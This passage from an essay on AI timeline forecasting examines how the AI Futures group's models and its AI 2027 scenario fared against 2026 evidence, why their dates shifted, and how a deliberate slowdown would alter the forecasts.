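| Extrapolate how much uplift each point of ECI brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
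| Full model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

To get the last date, they ran the August version many times with different parameter values and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 percent of the runs reached that speed-up. The February date is therefore based on outcomes that the forecasters had considered unlikely three months earlier.

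In the median case among those runs, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The model can produce a large speed-up that way, but the real one may have had another cause, such as better coding agents or new training methods. METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to training on its own is some evidence of another cause. Filtering can find the parameter values that best fit the evidence, but it can't add a cause that the model leaves out. The authors investigated why their model had missed the speed-up and reached no firm conclusion.

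The full model's earlier date comes partly from this higher starting taste and partly from further automation, which most of the simple methods ignore. So the five-month gap between February and July 2027 does not isolate the effect of the feedback loop. Also requiring the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May made the model's dates later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than the growth in most runs that reach 1.7.

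For SAR, the elaborate model gave a date between five and about 16 months earlier than the simple methods did, and it may have moved the date in the wrong direction. The model is more useful for the period after SAR. Extrapolating today's research taste can't predict how fast progress will be once AI does all the research, while the model at least connects that speed to quantities people can argue about, such as the value of computing power for experiments.

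### Grading AI 2027

The group also used its *AI 2027* scenario as a forecasting method. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each measurable prediction with events. In February 2026, they calculated that reality was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

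The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping predictions into categories gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging individual predictions gave 75 percent and taking their median gave 84 percent. At 58 percent, full coding automation arrives in April 2028, and at 84 percent, it arrives in May 2027. By July, more data had raised the preferred figure to about 75 percent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

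The individual predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation hit $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, while the scenario had predicted 85 percent. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

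The scenario's most important prediction here is how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup drives the whole feedback loop. By the group's own scoring, the speedup was only about 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress may really have changed that quickly, but such a large swing also means that nobody was measuring the speedup well.

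### Too sensitive, or learning from evidence?

Lifland's changing forecasts show why someone might give up on the model. In April 2025 he expected a superhuman coder in 2030. In December 2025 he expected AC in mid-2032, and in August 2026 he expected it in January 2030. By November 2026 he expected even SAR in 2027. An organization that had planned around his December date would have lost about five years of preparation time within a year. The December revision moved the date later because the authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would help with research. If METR is right, that revision was also a mistake, because AI's help turned out to be larger than they had assumed in any version.

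The defense of these revisions is that forecasts should change when the evidence does. The 2026 revisions followed longer time horizons and then METR's report, and each was published with reasons. The results of simple methods changed too. METR's own estimate of the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, depending on the data used, and Metaculus users moved their AGI median by about eight years without a model. Anyone who had relied on the three-parameter uplift model in August would also have had to decide how to handle METR's figures in November.

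All three revisions in 2026 went the same way, which is suspicious because a forecaster who uses evidence properly can't know in advance which way the next revision will go. But if each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The 4 percent is stronger evidence because it concerns a quantity the model was designed to predict, less than three months ahead. A trend line doesn't predict AI's share of the speed-up, so it couldn't have failed this test.

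On balance, the second reading fits the revisions better, but it doesn't make the dates reliable. The authors learned from data that the most distinctive part of their model was badly calibrated, and the model made it easy to see which assumption had failed. That is a reason to use the model to work out what follows from a given speed-up, but to be wary of its median until it has correctly predicted a speed-up in advance.

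### If governments or companies slow down

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group made this condition explicit in August, after realizing that its authors had been treating the question differently. To estimate when SAR will actually arrive, a reader must also forecast politics. Suppose SAR has a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60 percent, or 42 percent, so the median moves past 2027.

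Trend lines have the same problem, though less visibly, because they assume that the policies in force when the data were collected will continue. This assumption was harmless in most past years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that it no longer is, because politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops, and AI forecasters have a poor record of predicting either.

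Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, correctly anticipated chatbots that write out their reasoning, then agents, and was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it also predicted a big surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than Kokotajlo had feared, and an internet split into ideological camps, which didn't happen. *AI 2027* also did well on technology, but it predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, and they still compete. Nardo lists questions that extrapolating a trend can't answer, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate and whether a crisis over Taiwan will interrupt the chip supply.

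Lifland and colleagues published their November dates with a call to pause or slow frontier development and then reach an international agreement, because they think companies are not ready to control a SAR. If governments or companies take that advice, a SAR may not arrive in 2027, and nobody will be able to check whether it would have arrived then without the slowdown.
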